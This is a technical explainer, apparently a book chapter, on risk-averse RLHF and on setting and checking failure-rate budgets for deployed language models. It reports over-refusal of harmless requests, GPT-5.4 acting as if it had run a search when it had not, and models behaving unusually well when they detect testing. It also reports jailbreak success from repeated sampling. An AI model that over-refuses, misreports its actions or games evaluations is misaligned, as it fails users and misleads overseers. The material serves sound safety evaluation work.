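For RePULSe, the method that searches for rare bad responses, Zhao and colleagues plotted average reward minus the KL penalty against the share of responses whose reward fell below a very low threshold. Each point is an average over five or ten random seeds. They computed the error bars by bootstrapping, resampling the results with replacement 5,000 times, because the usual formula assumes a normal distribution and works badly for rates close to zero.

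A frontier joins the best of many settings, so it partly reflects luck. Scoring the chosen policies again on new prompts removes this advantage.

Comparisons should also cover a range of KL divergences. A cautious policy may look safe only because it has moved less, in which case stopping ordinary training earlier would do as well. Suppose the gold gain follows Gao's best-of-N curve, with d for the square root of the KL divergence. Ordinary training gives d(1 − 0.1d), and a pessimistic reward gives d(0.7 − 0.05d):

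| KL in nats | Ordinary gain | Pessimistic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 64 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

Pessimism lowers true average quality at 4 nats, where the proxy still predicts true quality well. At 64 nats it raises true average quality by half, because by then over-optimisation has undone much of the ordinary policy's gain. But the ordinary policy's best average quality, 2.50, is still higher than the pessimistic policy's. Similarly, in the summarisation experiment by Xu, Kang and colleagues, the pessimistic reward lost nearly all its advantage once ordinary PPO had a KL penalty. If a method needs extra models or samples, the ordinary policy should get the same extra computing power.

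The scores should come from a judge that was not used in training, and the judge must score each response instead of only picking winners. Even an unbiased judge's errors make the tail look worse than it is. If all responses have the same quality and the judge's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest-scoring fifth will appear 1.4 points worse than it is. Judging that fifth again independently removes this bias from its average score. However, some of those responses will be there only because of errors in the first scoring, so the true worst fifth may have a lower average than the second scores.

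### One policy with an adjustable risk level

Training a separate policy for each strength takes a lot of compute. Liu, Wu and colleagues instead train one policy, π(y | x, α), that takes the risk level as an input. They train it to maximise the CVaR of the KL-penalised reward, averaged over prompts and a range of α, using the threshold method described earlier.

The policy's weights depend on α through

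θ(α) = θ_ref + m₁(α)Δ₁ + … + m₅(α)Δ₅.

Each Δ is a low-rank adapter in the attention layers, and a small network turns α into the five mixing weights m, which sum to one. For a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time. With a single adapter instead of five, the score for the worst 20% of responses to harmful requests fell from 8.54 to 7.34. Using sixteen adapters gave almost no improvement over five.

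Liu and colleagues trained the policy for 10,000 updates. For each update, they drew eight prompts, gave each prompt a risk level of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and sampled 32 responses to it. They tested the policy at the levels in between, which it had not seen, by sampling 64 responses per prompt and averaging the lowest-scoring share.

They trained Pythia models of 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, continuing web text without toxicity, and answering harmful requests safely. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the third task. For the smallest model, the harmfulness scores (higher is safer) were:

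| Method | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with α written in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Blend of two neighbouring fixed policies | 7.20 | 8.54 |
| Best of five fixed policies | 8.48 | 9.16 |
| Risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Separate policy for each tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |

The standard deviations are about 0.2, so the last three rows are practically equal. Blending does worse because it averages the two policies' scores for each next token, which mostly reproduces what one of them already does. Suppose one policy nearly always gives a very guarded answer, the other nearly always gives an unsafe one, and both give a balanced answer 1% of the time. An equal blend of their response distributions gives the balanced answer only about 5% of the time.

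Liu and colleagues also used Gemma 4, a separate language model, to judge safety. The separately trained policies did slightly better than the risk-conditioned one in 11 of 12 comparisons, with win rates of 49% to 56%. Raising the risk-conditioned policy's input, α, from 0.16 to 0.46 reduced the harmfulness score for its worst 20% of responses from 8.55 to 6.12.

### Reading the cost in three tasks

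Liu and colleagues also trained policies at one fixed α by risk-averse RLHF and scored each of them at other levels. These are the results for the smallest model. Each cell gives the score for the worst 20% of responses and then for the worst 80%, and higher is better throughout:

| Trained at α | Film reviews | Toxicity | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66, 0.79 | −0.105, −0.086 | 8.48, 9.14 |
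| 0.3 | 0.58, 0.83 | −0.126, −0.082 | 7.01, 9.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.45, 0.84 | −0.174, −0.083 | 5.75, 9.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.38, 0.88 | −0.238, −0.084 | 5.47, 9.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.29, 0.89 | −0.292, −0.094 | 5.57, 8.74 |

On film reviews, training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raises the worst-20% score from 0.29 to 0.66 and lowers the worst-80% score from 0.89 to 0.79. On the other two tasks, it raises both scores.

One possible reason is that a single behavior, such as declining or changing the subject, makes nearly every response to a harmful request safer. The tail and the average then improve together, and the harmfulness score does not measure any loss of helpfulness. Making a review more positive, however, may require different changes for different responses.

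Weak optimisation is another likely reason. On harmfulness, the policy trained at 0.9 is 0.4 points behind on average over its worst 80% of responses. To catch up at α = 0.9, it would have to score 0.4 × 0.8/0.1 = 3.2 points higher on the next 10%. That seems unlikely, so training at 0.9 probably stopped well short of the best policy for its objective. The KL penalty, which the scores exclude, may explain some of the gap.

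The evidence that protection lowers average quality on film reviews is weak too. With five seeds and standard deviations of about 0.25, the drop of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.16, whereas the rise of 0.37 in the tail is more than twice its standard error. The drop is also measured on the worst 80% of responses. This leaves out the best fifth, where ordinary training may have its largest advantage, so the true mean could fall by more. The scores also come from the same kind of classifier that supplied the reward.

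The printed numbers are also inconsistent. For the film-review policy trained at 0.9, the paper gives an average score of 0.69 for the worst 60% of responses and 0.89 for the worst 80%. The responses in between would have to average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49, but each score is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

The results for the larger models don't resolve the question. In the corresponding table for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the fixed policies' 20 film-review scores are all exactly 0.01 higher than for the smallest model, their 20 toxicity scores all exactly 0.005 higher, and their 20 harmfulness scores all exactly 0.05 higher. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the harmfulness scores are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Separate training runs would not normally differ by a constant. Without an explanation, the table can illustrate how to read a trade-off, but it is poor evidence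 of the trade-off's size.

### Counting refusals and bland answers

A policy that refused every request would do very well on a harmfulness score. The developer therefore also needs to test the policy on harmless prompts, especially those that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which a model may refuse to answer because of the word "kill".

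Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open models. Some of their results on one benchmark were:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the refusal rate and the rate of unsafe answers was almost zero (−0.03). Qwen refused less often than Llama and also gave fewer unsafe answers, so at least some of Llama's refusals did not make it safer. But models differ in many ways, so this does not mean that a developer can make a particular model safer without causing more refusals. The two judges also agreed much more about refusals than about unsafe answers.

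Tests on a single model do show a loss in quality. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), safety fine-tuning raised full refusals of difficult but harmless prompts from 26% to 40%. The paper's own method raised them to only 30%, but it partly refused another 10% of prompts, compared with 1% after fine-tuning. Counting partial refusals, the totals are 40% for the paper's method and 41% for fine-tuning. Partial refusals were typically over 2,000 characters long and may have contained useful help, so their usefulness needs to be scored separately.

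Some of the loss in average quality seems avoidable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless phrases that appear in harmful training prompts, and reuses those phrases in harmless training prompts. This improved safety and led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than training with generic harmless data did. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removes the statement of refusal from the training responses and keeps the explanation. Models trained this way answered more harmless requests, with no consistent loss of safety. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits instead of deciding only whether to refuse, and reports gains in both safety and helpfulness.

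Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It chose a wide safety margin on cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5.1, accepting that the model's classifiers would block some harmless uses.

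Average quality depends on how the evaluator scores a refusal. When Claude Fable 5 declined a task, an older model could answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A developer should score whatever the user would receive.

Bland answers are harder to detect because the policy does respond. The factual news summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues studied became safer partly by leaving out numbers. For each test prompt, a developer can list the facts or steps a good answer needs and count how many the policy gives. Length is a poor substitute for this count because a long answer can consist mostly of warnings.

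### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

Some loss of average quality is unavoidable when the best policy for the tail differs from the best policy for the mean. If the reward were exactly right and the policy could change without limit, always giving the highest-scoring response to each prompt would maximise both. The two goals conflict once something limits the policy, such as the KL penalty.

Suppose a reference policy gives a bad answer (score 0) 10% of the time, a decent one (0.8) 60% of the time and an excellent one (1) 30% of the time. Removing the bad answers and keeping the others in proportion takes log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats of KL divergence. With that budget, the best policies for the two goals are:

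| Policy | Bad | Decent | Excellent | Mean | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.780 | 0.400 |
| Best for the mean | 1% | 53% | 46% | 0.883 | 0.759 |
| Best for the worst fifth | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The last policy uses its whole KL budget on the bad answers, while the one above it uses part of the budget to turn decent answers into excellent ones. Better training cannot remove this difference of 0.016 in the mean at the same KL divergence, but a larger budget could if the policy used it well.

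A loss is avoidable if another policy within the same limits would have a better mean and an equally good tail. A badly sized ambiguity set is one cause. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, show that a little robustness should be cheap. For small δ, the robust objective is approximately

average reward − kδ × variance of the reward,

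where k is a constant. At the ordinary optimum the average is flat, so a small move away from it, proportional to δ, lowers the average only in proportion to δ². The variance falls in proportion to δ. Halving a small δ therefore halves the benefit but cuts the cost to a quarter.

In Gotoh and colleagues' investment portfolio example, a moderate value of δ, which sets the amount of protection, cut the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. Choosing δ by average performance alone would have set it to zero, giving no protection, while the conventional confidence levels of 90% to 99% gave overly cautious portfolios. They recommend instead estimating both the mean and the variance on resampled data and choosing δ from the resulting curve. Their theory assumes that the reward is concave, which is generally not true with neural networks, so it is only a guide for language models.

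Average quality depends on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size, as the low score of worst-value DRO in the DRRO benchmark suggests. Poor uncertainty estimates cause another avoidable loss by penalising good responses and missing bad ones. Weak optimisation is a third possible cause. If a policy trained for the mean has a lower mean than one trained for the tail, the developer should train it longer or with different settings before drawing conclusions about a trade-off.

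### When new labels help more than caution

Pessimism avoids responses that the preference data barely covers, and new comparisons can show which of those responses are excellent. New comparisons can also correct errors that every model in an ensemble shares. Xu, Kang and colleagues note that collecting preferences during training can overcome the limits of a fixed dataset but costs more.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated labelling in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy reward model and ran PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels.

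After one round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the first one, so at least part of the benefit came from which responses were labelled. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

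When the proxy reward models were small, averaging those from all rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one. With larger proxies, taking either the average or the minimum of their rewards worked almost as well by the fourth round as training on the pooled data. All of these methods received new labels, so the experiment does not compare collecting labels with using pessimism on the same budget. It does suggest that pooling the data is a better first step than combining small reward models.

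Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was safest. When training continued from a policy that had already over-optimised badly, new labels often failed to repair it.

The choice of responses to label also matters. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a way to sample response pairs for comparison. In its experiments, ordinary sampling eventually reached about the same reward as PILAF, but at a much higher KL divergence.

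Halving the standard error for a type of response takes roughly four times as many comparisons, so a type with 4 comparisons needs 12 more and a type with 400 needs 1,200 more. New labels are therefore most useful for types of response that have few comparisons and that the policy has started to favour. A cautious objective is the better choice when labels would arrive too late, when annotators can't judge the answers reliably, or when failures are so rare that labelling ordinary samples would seldom find one.

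### Choosing a point on the frontier

A developer can choose a policy in six steps:

1. Tune ordinary training first, including β and the stopping point, so that the baseline is not already over-optimised.
2. Train at four or five strengths of caution with at least three seeds each, and save checkpoints at several KL divergences.
3. Score every policy on the same prompts for average quality, the tail, refusals of harmless requests and missing content.
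4. Drop the policies that another policy beats on all of these measures by more than the noise.
5. Decide how much average quality an improvement in the tail is worth, and choose the policy with the best combined score.
6. Score that policy and its neighbours again on new prompts, with a second judge.

The film-review scores above illustrate step 5, with the worst 80% standing in for the average. If a point in the tail counts a third as much as a point in the average, the policy trained at α = 0.3 scores highest, with 0.83 + 0.58/3 = 1.02. The policies trained at 0.1 and 0.9 get 1.01 and 0.99. If the two count equally, the policy trained at 0.1 scores highest, with 1.45 against 1.41 for the policy trained at 0.3.

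When the chosen policy loses more average quality than expected, the developer should look at the responses that the ordinary policy favors and the chosen policy avoids. If people rate them as good, the uncertainty estimate is too high for those responses, and a smaller ambiguity set or some new labels should recover part of the loss. If people rate them as bad, the proxy overstated the ordinary policy's quality, and the apparent loss was not real.

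## Setting and checking a risk budget for deployment

The policy a developer picks from the frontier will still fail sometimes. Whoever deploys it has to decide in advance how many failures are tolerable, then test whether the policy stays below that limit. The test can take tens of thousands of responses, and its result holds only while the model, the prompts and the users stay roughly the same.

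### From a tolerable harm to a rate

A budget starts with a definition of failure that two reviewers would apply the same way. For a coding assistant, "is careless with data" is too vague, but "deletes a file that the user did not ask it to delete" works. The deployer then estimates how many responses the assistant will give and what the consequences of failures will be. Suppose the assistant gives 3 million responses a month, backups restore the file after 49 of every 50 deletions, and the deployer will accept one permanent loss a month. The deployer can then tolerate 50 deletions a month, or 1 in 60,000 responses.

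A low failure rate can still produce many failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million responses contain about 100 failures. An agent is more likely to fail during a run than at any single step, because it takes many steps. If each of 200 steps fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that an agent's steps are not independent, because each one builds on earlier steps. Adding up the failure probabilities of the steps bounds a run's chance of failure without assuming independence, and here gives at most 200/10,000 = 2%. If failures cluster in the same runs, fewer runs contain one. In the extreme case where a run fails at every step or at none, only 0.01% of runs fail. Counting failed runs directly is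 safer, because step 150 may be much riskier for a confused agent than any step in a short test.

A failure rate counts all failures equally. If their severity varies, the deployer can instead limit the CVaR of harm, which is the average harm over a chosen fraction of the worst responses, such as the worst 1%. Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 100, and 1 response in 1,000 is harmful while the rest score 0. The worst 1% of responses then average 1 if every harmful response scores 10, and 10 if every harmful response scores 100. But rare severe failures can produce the same CVaR as more frequent mild ones. A harm of 50 in 1 response in 1,000 gives an average of 5, as does a harm of 5 in 1 response in 100. Outcomes that should almost never happen therefore need a separate limit on how often they occur.

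### Training settings are not failure rates

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence. Doubling both β and every reward gives the same policy, so β = 0.1 means little without the scale of the rewards. The level α in CVaR is the share of worst outcomes that training averages over. It does not determine the failure rate, so a policy trained at α = 5% may fail in 0.1% of cases or in 30%. With a risk-conditioned policy, the deployer can change α at run time but still has to measure the failure rate at each setting.

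The size δ of an ambiguity set can be used to turn a failure rate measured in testing into a bound on the failure rate in deployment. If a policy fails on a share p of test prompts, and the deployed prompts are within total variation distance δ of the test prompts, it fails on at most p + δ of the deployed prompts. With p = 1 in 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 10.01%, which is useless as a guarantee. In the ambiguity set for CVaR at 5%, no prompt is more than 20 times as likely as in the test, which gives a better bound of 20p, or 1 in 500.

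### Counting clean trials

A policy with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound after a clean test. Each failure raises the bound:

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to certify 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
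| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The deployer has to fix n before the test starts. Someone who extends the test after every failure until the bound looks good will certify bad policies more than 5% of the time.

To pass reliably, a policy has to fail much less often than the budget allows. A policy that fails once in 20,000 responses has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to public benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, supports an upper bound of only 1 in 174 on the failure rate.

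The trials also have to be independent, but benchmarks often contain many variants of one template. With m prompts per template and a correlation ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 25 and ρ = 0.1 the factor is 3.4, so 30,000 prompts give as much information as about 8,800 independent ones. Kaur treats this shortcut as approximate and recommends a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial.

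When an expert attacker sends a hundred probes and bases each on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. That one trial can still provide a lot of evidence. If a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a passive benchmark to shift the odds as far toward a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000. Testers can measure the 90% figure only by attacking a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report such a figure.

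Judging errors matter more when failures are rare. If a judge catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no flagged failures rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If the judge also wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses, then in 30,000 responses from a policy exactly at the budget of 1 in 10,000, it will flag about 30 good responses and two or three real failures. People therefore have to check every flag before calculating a failure rate.

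### Testing on realistic traffic

A bound applies only to the kind of prompts used in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur found no large public dataset of such attacks.

OpenAI can test new models on its own traffic. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier deployment, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. A grader model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, and the researchers used the resulting rates to forecast those after release. Across the GPT-5-series models they studied, the forecasts were off by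 a factor of 1.75 on average.

Individual errors were sometimes much larger. In some responses, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A deployer with a budget of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model based on that forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, which better engineering might remove. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

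The same grader measured both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a failure it overlooks would be missing from both. The realistic prompts were also harder to recognise as tests, though. A detector model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of the transcripts from the simulated deployment. A model that can't tell it is being tested has less opportunity to behave unusually well during the test.

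### Forecasting failures too rare to count

Counting failures becomes impractical when they are rare. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead. They find each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, by sampling many responses or reading the probability directly from the model. A query with p = 0.001 usually looks safe in a single trial, but its value of p helps to show how quickly risk rises towards the worst queries.

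The method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly with ψ. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by a constant. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the constant is 4/6. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

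Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. The forecast's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts were far off. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same content. The forecasts also assume that deployed queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the tests did not cover attackers who adapt.

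If the developer can alter the model's internal activations, importance sampling needs fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and reweight its samples to match the original model, similar to how RePULSe reweights samples from its second model. Suppose the copy answers harmfully 10% of the time and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

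Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the estimate will be too low if the copy rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce. They also found that harmless-looking rewording can change a query's risk by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk of its rewordings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the probability of extreme resource use varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

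### Conformal risk control

The methods so far check a finished system. Conformal risk control adjusts a system until it meets a budget. It needs a setting λ that can only reduce the loss as it rises, such as the share of responses that go to a human reviewer. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, set out the rule. The deployer collects n calibration cases, computes the loss Lᵢ(λ) of each at every setting, and chooses the smallest λ for which

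[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ b.

Here B is the largest possible loss and b is the budget, which these papers usually call α. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 1%, the rule accepts a setting that fails on at most nine of 1,000 calibration cases.

The rule guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most b. If the deployer knew the next case's loss, they could average it with the other n losses and choose a setting that keeps the average within b. The rule replaces the unknown loss with B, its largest possible value, so it picks a setting at least as cautious as the full average would require. Since the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, its expected loss can't exceed b.

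That last step needs exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Random draws from one stream of traffic satisfy this condition, but it may not hold when the calibration cases are from March and the new case is from November.

The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the deployer might have drawn. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, the rule can accept a setting after 9,999 clean cases, but the 95% upper bound on that setting's risk is about 1 in 3,300, roughly three times the budget. A deployer who needs confidence in the specific system in use should apply the stricter test.

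### Tail limits calibrated to human ratings

An early step beyond limits on the average loss was *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), in which Zollo, Morrill and colleagues chose among prompts for a model by computing upper bounds on several risk measures, including measures of the tail. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, filter the model's responses instead. They use a cheap automatic score to decide what to accept, and human ratings to decide where to set the threshold. For a limit on the worst 10%, the calibration has four steps:

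1. Sample a set of responses to each prompt, and have people rate how harmful each response is.
2. For each threshold, keep the responses with automatic scores below it, and record the worst human rating among them. If none remain, record zero, because the system would decline to answer.
3. Average the worst 10% of the recorded ratings across prompts, and add 1.64 standard errors to get a 95% upper bound.
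4. Choose the highest threshold at which this bound, and the bound at every lower threshold, is within the budget.

The limit applies to the worst accepted response, so the deployer may choose among accepted responses by any method, including the cautious ones described earlier.

They tested this on 10,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. The budgets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and the limits applied to the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of prompts. The measured CVaR stayed within the budget on the test prompts. When the automatic scores agreed more closely with the ratings, the system needed fewer samples per answer.

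The "human" ratings of these responses came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, rather than from people. The proxy score came from a version of the same classifier that the researchers had retrained on biased data. Rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The experiment is therefore a good test of the statistics, but it doesn't test how consistently people judge harm.

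The main guarantee is also exact only as the number of calibration prompts approaches infinity. Chen and colleagues compared two alternatives with guarantees that hold for any number of calibration prompts, but both were more cautious and needed more samples per answer. With 6,000 calibration prompts, the simpler alternative must assign the highest possible score to the top 1.75% of prompts. If that score is 1, those prompts alone add 0.175 to the average for the worst 10%.

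Chen and colleagues suggest sampling until a response passes the threshold, but this could break the guarantee. A difficult prompt could take more attempts than the calibration allowed, and the calibration would have counted that prompt as a harmless refusal. The deployer should use the same limit on attempts as the calibration and decline to answer once it is reached.

### Switching to a more cautious model

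Overman and Bayati use conformal risk control to decide when a primary model should hand a choice to a guardian, which may be a safer model or a person. The primary model scores every option, and the system keeps those within λ of the highest score. If only one remains, the system returns it. Otherwise the guardian chooses among the remaining options. Raising λ sends more cases to the guardian.

In one test, the options were pairs of responses from a safety dataset, where one was more helpful and the other safer. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the guardian picked the response that the dataset labelled less severe, on a scale from 0 to 3. The budget limited the average excess severity:

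| Budget | Matches the more helpful response | Excess severity | Cases sent to guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 51.9% | 0.68 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 39.3% | 0.38 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 27.0% | 0.16 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 21.4% | 0.08 | 92% |
| Guardian only | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

At every budget, the average over 30 runs stayed within the limit, but some individual runs exceeded it. At a budget of 0.4, the standard deviation between runs was 0.064, so about a third of the runs exceeded the budget if the results were roughly normal. The primary model alone matched the annotators' choice of the more helpful response barely more often than chance, so these results are better evidence that severity was controlled than that helpfulness was preserved.

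In a second test, on factual multiple-choice questions, the small model GPT-4.1 nano was the primary and GPT-4.1 was the guardian. With a budget of 10 percentage points of lost accuracy, the combination answered 76.6% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for GPT-4.1 alone, and cost about two thirds as much. It beat random switching at the same cost by three percentage points. The budget limits only the accuracy lost relative to the guardian, so a deployer with an absolute limit on errors has to add the guardian's own errors. Overman and Bayati tested only choices from a fixed list and leave free text to future work.

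### Training with the risk limit in place

Calibrating after training can be expensive, because the model may have to refuse or escalate many harmless cases to meet the budget. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, include the calibration in training. They first extend conformal risk control to CVaR, using the threshold form given earlier with losses in place of scores:

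min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }.

Any fixed t gives an upper bound on the CVaR. The quantity in braces is an ordinary average, so the usual rule applies to it, provided the deployer chooses t without looking at the calibration cases.

Controlling rarer tails takes more data here too. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.1, controlling the mean takes at least 9 calibration cases and controlling the CVaR of the worst 1% takes at least 999, even if every recorded loss is zero.

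Training then splits each batch in two. One half is used to set λ, and the other to measure the model's performance at that λ. The gradient includes the effect of the model's weights on λ, so the model learns to perform well under the limit. After training, the developer recalibrates λ on fresh data.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on medical images and battery trading, not on language models. When they calibrated an image model to miss at most 1% of tumour pixels, it wrongly flagged as much as 80% of healthy pixels. Training with the limit reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average across the limits they tried. In battery trading with a CVaR limit, training this way improved the average result by 7% to 23%. The same approach might reduce unnecessary refusals in a language model, but text generation samples tokens at random, which makes the gradient harder to compute.

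### How a sound budget fails

Because users can retry, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per attempt gives a script that makes 10,000 attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% at least once when it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. If a user then shares a prompt that works half the time, the original failure rate no longer holds for traffic that includes that prompt.

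Ordinary traffic also changes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, partly because of updates to the system prompt. A deployment can therefore exceed a risk budget that has no margin, even if the model does not change.

As in training, more data cannot correct a judge's consistent bias. If raters fail to notice when confident medical advice is wrong, a threshold calibrated to their ratings will let that advice through.

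Repeated use of the same test also weakens it. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such policies and releases any that pass, the chance of releasing at least one is about 64%. Lowering the allowed error for each policy to 5%/20 reduces that chance to about 5%, but requires about 60,000 trials without a failure per policy. Developers can also unintentionally tune a system to a fixed set of calibration prompts, so the final check needs prompts that nobody has used for tuning.

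### Monitoring and recalibration

Monitoring should begin with a random sample of real responses, whether or not a filter has flagged them. If the budget is one failure per 10,000 responses and reviewers check 30,000 responses a month, they should find about three failures a month when the system is at its limit. An alarm set at eight failures would go off by mistake in about 1% of months and would catch a tripled failure rate in about two of every three months. With only 10,000 reviews a month, an alarm set at four failures would catch a tripled rate in only about one of every three months.

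Reviewing mostly flagged responses finds more failures but doesn't show that the unflagged responses meet the risk budget. Suppose a filter flags 1% of responses and reviewers find no failures in 2,000 unflagged ones. The upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged responses is still 15 in 10,000, which is 15 times the budget of 1 in 10,000.

A deployer can write the rules down before release:

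1. Set the internal target well below the budget. If forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two, aim for half the budget or less.
2. Recalibrate after any change to the model, system prompt, tools, filter or judge, and whenever the mix of users or topics shifts noticeably.
3. Calibrate on recent traffic. Williams and colleagues suspect that the latest conversations would have improved their forecasts.
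4. Have people regularly re-rate a sample of the judge's decisions, including responses that it passed.
5. Keep a safer setting ready, such as sending more cases to a guardian, and switch to it when the alarm goes off, before investigating.
6. Fix known failures immediately, even if the overall rate is within the budget, because attackers can repeat them.

### Who decides what is acceptable

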